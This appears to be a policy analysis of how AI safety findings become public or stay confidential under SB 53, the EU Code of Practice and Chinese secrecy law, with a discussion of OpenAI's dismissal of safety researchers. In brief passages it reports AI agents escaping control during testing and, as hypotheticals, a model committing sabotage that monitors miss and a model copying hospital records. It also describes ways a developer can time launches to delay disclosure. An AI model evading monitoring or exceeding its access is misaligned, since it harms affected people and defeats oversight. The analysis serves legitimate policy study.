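Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

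The researchers dispute this account. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI models open to monitoring, and the three researchers said in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made staff more afraid to disagree openly.

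Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI could have authorised Korbak to talk to METR and still had rules on what he could share and how. Without seeing the messages and policies, outsiders cannot judge whether he broke those rules or the company used them as a pretext.

SB 53 would probably not protect the communications with METR, even if they revealed a serious danger, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI's management. The researchers would have a better claim if they had also raised a catastrophic risk with a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. Their letter could not support such a claim, since they published it after losing their jobs. A developer can give its staff more freedom by contract, as Anthropic did when it agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR.

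Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that the firings showed that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That was nearly true in October, because California did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable under SB 53. In November, the California Attorney General made another finding public in a complaint alleging that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the state asks a court to order OpenAI to produce the rest, the company will probably have no foreign secrecy law to cite in its defence.

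## Whether a published finding can stay confidential elsewhere

Once a company posts a biology result on its website to comply with California's SB 53, officials in Brussels and journalists in Shanghai can read it too. China blocks many foreign websites, but enough people there get around the blocks that the page isn't secret in China either. A result published in one place is therefore no longer secret anywhere, though the law may still treat it as secret. The company may also have left most of the finding unpublished.

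### Trade secrets and export controls

American, European and Chinese law define a trade secret in much the same way. WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that the EU definition follows the wording of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's intellectual property agreement.

- In the United States, the U.S. Code (2021) sets much the same test as California's statute, but also requires that others cannot readily find the information out. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, puts the first point more simply: the information must be "actually secret".
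- In the EU, under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), people who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must also have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it.
- In China, the information must be unknown to the public, have commercial value and be subject to confidentiality measures. Rules in force since 1 June 2026 count anything "publicly disclosed in publications or other media" as publicly known, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026).

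Publishing a transparency report ends this protection for everything in it, and deleting the page does not restore the protection. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that a company loses its rights in a trade secret when it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. A confidential report to the AI Office does not end the protection, because the officials who read it have a duty to keep it confidential.

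The company keeps its rights in whatever it left out. It can publish that novices did much better with its model and still protect the method it used to train the model for the test. The EU definition also covers information that is secret in "the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a test protocol could qualify even if every task came from a textbook, as long as outsiders did not know how the company selected, ordered and scored them. In China, even data from a failed experiment can have commercial value. CMS's *China Released Provisions on the Protection of Trade Secrets* (2026) reads this as protecting research results at every stage.

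Publication also lets the AI Office say more. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), the EU's General Court held that professional secrecy covers information only if few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. A result on the company's own website is no longer known to only a few people, so an official could repeat it, but still could not reveal that the Model Report contains a worse figure.

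Export controls mostly follow the same logic. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, part of the US export regulations, unclassified technology on a website open to everyone is "published" and falls outside the rules. The exceptions are some encryption software and certain computer files for making guns. The EU's export rules also exempt information in the public domain, and China's draft controls exempt technology that is already public. The US exemption applies only if readers are free to pass the information on, so a report that a company sends in confidence to 20 selected laboratories does not count as published. A test score alone would rarely be controlled technology, but a detailed account of how the company trained the model might be.

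### Classified information

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an unauthorised disclosure of "identical or similar information" does not automatically declassify classified information, even if anyone can now read it.

The American Civil Liberties Union tested this rule after WikiLeaks published thousands of US diplomatic cables, by asking the State Department for 23 of them under the Freedom of Information Act. *When Does Public Disclosure Make Secrecy Moot?* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that the department released redacted versions of 11 and withheld the other 12, although the full text of all 23 was online. In July 2012 a federal judge sided with the department because the government had never officially acknowledged the leaked texts. Techdirt's *Court Says State Department Can Live In Fantasyland* (2012) ridiculed the ruling and pointed out that lawyers for Guantánamo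 detainees could not look at leaked documents about their own clients. Keeping the cables classified mainly restricted people who worked for the government or needed its permission, while everyone else could read them.

Few frontier findings are classified. The 2009 order covers only information that the federal government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Except for nuclear weapons data, a result that a company obtained with its own money and staff does not become classified just because it is alarming. A contractor or grantee that produces something it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A developer that ran the biology experiment under a federal contract could therefore have to wait a month to learn whether it could publish.

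American officials also have little power to make public information secret. Once the government has properly declassified and released information, an agency can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, the agency can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. That is practically impossible for a web page that thousands of people have copied. Abel argues in *Do you have to keep the government's secrets?* that prosecutions over documents classified after their release would face serious hurdles beyond those in ordinary leak cases.

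Chinese law is less explicit about leaks, but state secrets probably keep their status too. The *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法* (Xinhua, 2024) defines a state secret as a matter that the authorities have designated by legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time. Secrecy therefore depends on an official decision, and it usually ends when the period expires, as China Justice Observer explains, or when the authorities declassify the matter early. China's rules on investigating leaks, the *泄密案件查处办法*, also require investigators to establish the classification level of what leaked and to demand remedial measures, which would make little sense if the leak had ended the secrecy. A defendant could still argue that something the whole world knows no longer fits the legal definition.

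Chinese courts are unlikely to question an official decision to classify information. According to a court digest on the website of a city personnel bureau, 宁国市人社局's *政府信息公开中对涉及国家秘密信息的审查与认定* (2021), once the authorities have designated government information a state secret, agencies should not release it even if they were previously supposed to publish it. In disputes over access, judges check whether the agency followed the classification procedure, not whether the secrecy is justified. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over a database of Chinese oil wells, despite his defence that the database had been commercially available and that the authorities had classified it only after the sale.

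### The biology result in four jurisdictions

Suppose a large developer asks novices to plan a 100-step biology task. On average they complete 62 steps with the developer's new model and 38 without it, and the company concludes that the model has crossed a danger threshold. In February 2027 the company releases the model in California, New York and Europe, where it has signed the Code of Practice. Unusually, it also runs a public chatbot on the model in China.

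| Detail | California and New York | EU | China | After publication in California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The headline: much better plans with the model, threshold crossed | Company publishes a summary | AI Office receives it; public summary only if necessary | Not part of the filing, but officials could ask for it | Public everywhere |
| The scores, 62 and 38 | Company may leave them out | AI Office receives them | Same | Confidential, unless readers can calculate them |
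| The protocol: tasks, scoring and preparation of the model | Company may leave it out | AI Office receives it | Same | Confidential |
| Sample outputs | Company may leave them out | AI Office receives at least five, chosen at random | Officials see answers to their own questions | Confidential, though users may get similar answers |

The details in the lower three rows stay confidential for different reasons, which affect how someone could obtain them. In the EU, a public office holds the protocol, so a journalist can ask for it and challenge a refusal in court. In California, the state has no copy, so a public-records request would produce nothing, and the Attorney General would have to demand the protocol from the company.

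The company can end this confidentiality whenever it likes. The European Commission lets signatories deliver a Model Report through "a publicly accessible link", so a developer could deliver its report to the AI Office by posting the whole document on its website. It has good reason to withhold the dangerous passages, but it is largely free to decide whether to publish the rest.

Releasing the model also makes the sample outputs harder to protect. Customers can ask the model similar questions and publish its answers. Safeguards will block many of these attempts, and companies often run these tests on a version that lacks the usual refusals and is not available to customers. But if the company publishes the model's weights, anyone with the skill can remove the refusals and produce answers much like those in the AI Office's file.

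### Working out what a company withheld

Readers can sometimes recover a missing number by comparing two public documents. For example, the company's Californian report might give the improvement as 63%, while its European summary, written by a different team, gives it as 24 steps out of 100. Neither document contains a score. But if novices without the model completed *s* steps, then 0.63 × *s* = 24, so they completed about 38 steps without the model and about 62 with it.

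Rounding gives only limited protection. From "about 60%" and "about 25 steps", a reader would calculate scores of 42 and 67, each within five steps of the actual score. A trade secret must not be readily ascertainable, so a company would struggle to claim one in a score that anyone could calculate from the company's own publications.

Subtotals can reveal more sensitive facts. The 100 steps might fall into five stages of 20. The company might publish the total score of 62 and the scores for four stages (10, 11, 9 and 13), but withhold the fifth score because that stage is the most hazardous. The four published scores add up to 43, so a malicious reader can work out that the model scored 19 out of 20 on the missing stage and is most useful there. Statistics offices have long faced the same problem with tables about small groups of people, and they often remove a second figure so that nobody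 can calculate the first.

The published documents do not have to contain numbers. The note explaining a redaction in the Californian report can reveal that one step caused particular concern, even if the European summary of the same test omits that step with no sign of the omission.

People already read AI companies' documents this way. Readers could work out GPT-6 Astra's missing cyber tier, and Gallagher inferred which model Google's Deep Think had been running on. Both inferences concerned labels and timing. Readers cannot reconstruct a laboratory protocol or a transcript from a summary, and outsiders cannot compare the Model Report with anything unless it leaks or parts of it become public in a court case.

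Under the 2009 order, the US government can classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none reveals alone, but this power does not extend to a company's own documents. A developer could redact a harmless-looking figure under SB 53 by showing that public safety required it, but it would be simpler to have one person check every public version before any of them is published.

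### Four other findings

A finding about a model that never leaves the company can stay confidential in all four jurisdictions. If a developer uses an unreleased model to write code, and in 14 of 200 test runs the model commits sabotage that the monitoring software misses, California and New York receive a summary in confidence, and China's filing rules do not apply. The EU's AI Office may learn that a stronger model is coming, because Model Reports for products already on sale outline the developer's plans, but it would probably not learn about the 14 runs.

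That secrecy may end if the company releases the model. The California Legislature requires frameworks to cover internal use, so the sabotage test arguably belongs in the transparency report. But the state's copy of the earlier summary is still exempt from records requests.

A regulator's own finding can stay secret even if a company publishes an identical one. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directed federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Agencies can share the results with developers "as appropriate". A developer that had measured the same ability could publish its own score in California while the government's score stayed classified. In the EU, if the published finding was that novices completed 62 steps and the AI Office's own test found 81, the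 office's figure would stay confidential unless it found a legal ground to release it. In China, a regulator's unclassified result could be a work secret. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* explains that the duty to protect such secrets falls mainly on government staff, so it would not by itself stop a company that had reached the same result from publishing it.

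An incident can become public through its victim. Suppose a model enters an American hospital's network during a badly configured test and copies 300 patients' records, without hurting anyone. The developer probably has nothing to report to California or New York, and the breach is too small for China's thresholds. If the developer has signed the Code, it may have to report to the AI Office in confidence within five days. But US health privacy law generally requires the hospital to tell the patients within 60 days, and any of them can tell the press. The public would then know about the intrusion, but the model's logs and the analysis of the cause would stay with the developer and the AI Office.

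The news could also lead other companies to produce confidential findings. The Code lists incidents involving "a similar model" among its examples of reasons to update a Model Report. If the hospital's letter gave a developer in Paris good reason to doubt its own safety case, it would have to reassess its model and send the results to the AI Office, and the public might never see them.

The last finding comes from a company in Hangzhou that offers a frontier model in California and Europe. If the company is a large developer and its novices complete 62 steps with the model and 38 without it, it has to publish the headline result in California, as any other large developer would. China's cyberspace authorities may never have asked about pathogens, so Chinese officials and users could first learn of the result from the company's American website. If the authorities then classified it, people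 outside China could still quote it. An employee in Hangzhou who repeated it to a foreign journalist would take a serious risk, because a Chinese court might accept the classification without asking whether the result was already public. The Chinese law requires authorities to publish anything that must be public under laws and administrative regulations, but this almost certainly covers only Chinese laws and so wouldn't include California's.

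### Launch dates, internal use and labels

A company can influence when a finding becomes public by choosing where to launch first. If it releases the model in California on 1 March 2027 and in Europe on 1 June, the main finding is public from March, but the AI Office may not receive the details until June. Delaying the European launch postpones the fuller report to the AI Office without withholding any information from the public.

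A company could hide more by launching in Europe first. The AI Office would receive the Model Report by 1 March, or by 22 March if the company used the 15-day extension, but the public might get nothing until the Californian launch in June. This would be legally risky for a company in San Francisco, because SB 53 has no territorial clause and the European launch might itself count as deployment. A developer in Paris with no American operations would have a much better argument that it had no duty to Californians before June.

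Companies have staggered launches for regulatory reasons. In June 2023, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had not seen the company's privacy assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both cases came before the AI Act's duties for model providers began, and neither is evidence that a company was hiding a safety finding.

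A developer can delay publication for longer by keeping the model internal, but it gives up sales. Early access can also trigger publication. The June 2026 order lets developers voluntarily give the federal government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Government testing would normally count as evaluation, not deployment. But if a partner such as a power company used the model to secure its own network, the developer would have to publish its transparency report when that partner got access, perhaps weeks before the general release.

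A developer could also keep its largest model inside the company and sell a smaller one trained on the larger model's outputs. SB 53 does not clearly count the computing used to train the larger model toward the smaller model's total. The smaller model might therefore fall below 10^26 operations and need no transparency report, even if it had acquired much of the larger one's knowledge of biology. This would be harder in the EU, where the threshold is ten times lower and the AI Act's recitals count computing used to generate synthetic data.

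Companies have delayed or omitted disclosures before because of how they classified a model. In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users as an "experimental" release and published its model card about three weeks later. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. SB 53 was not yet law. Neither explanation would be enough today for a model above the act's computing threshold, because the act has no exception for experimental releases and defines a frontier model by computing power, not by whether it is the company's best.

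A company that wants to disclose little has a better chance if it calls a new version a minor update. Under SB 53, it could argue that the change is not substantial enough to require a new transparency report, much as Google argued that its earlier evaluations still applied to Deep Think.

The same argument is weaker under the Code. It lists further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use among the changes that can require an updated Model Report. Modes like Deep Think get better answers through that extra computing power. If such an upgrade raised the novices' score from 62 steps to 75, the AI Office would probably receive the new figure before the upgrade went on sale in Europe, or within 15 business days if the Office allowed a delay. In California, the company could leave the old report on its website as long as it made no misleading claims about the upgraded model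 and could defend calling the change minor.
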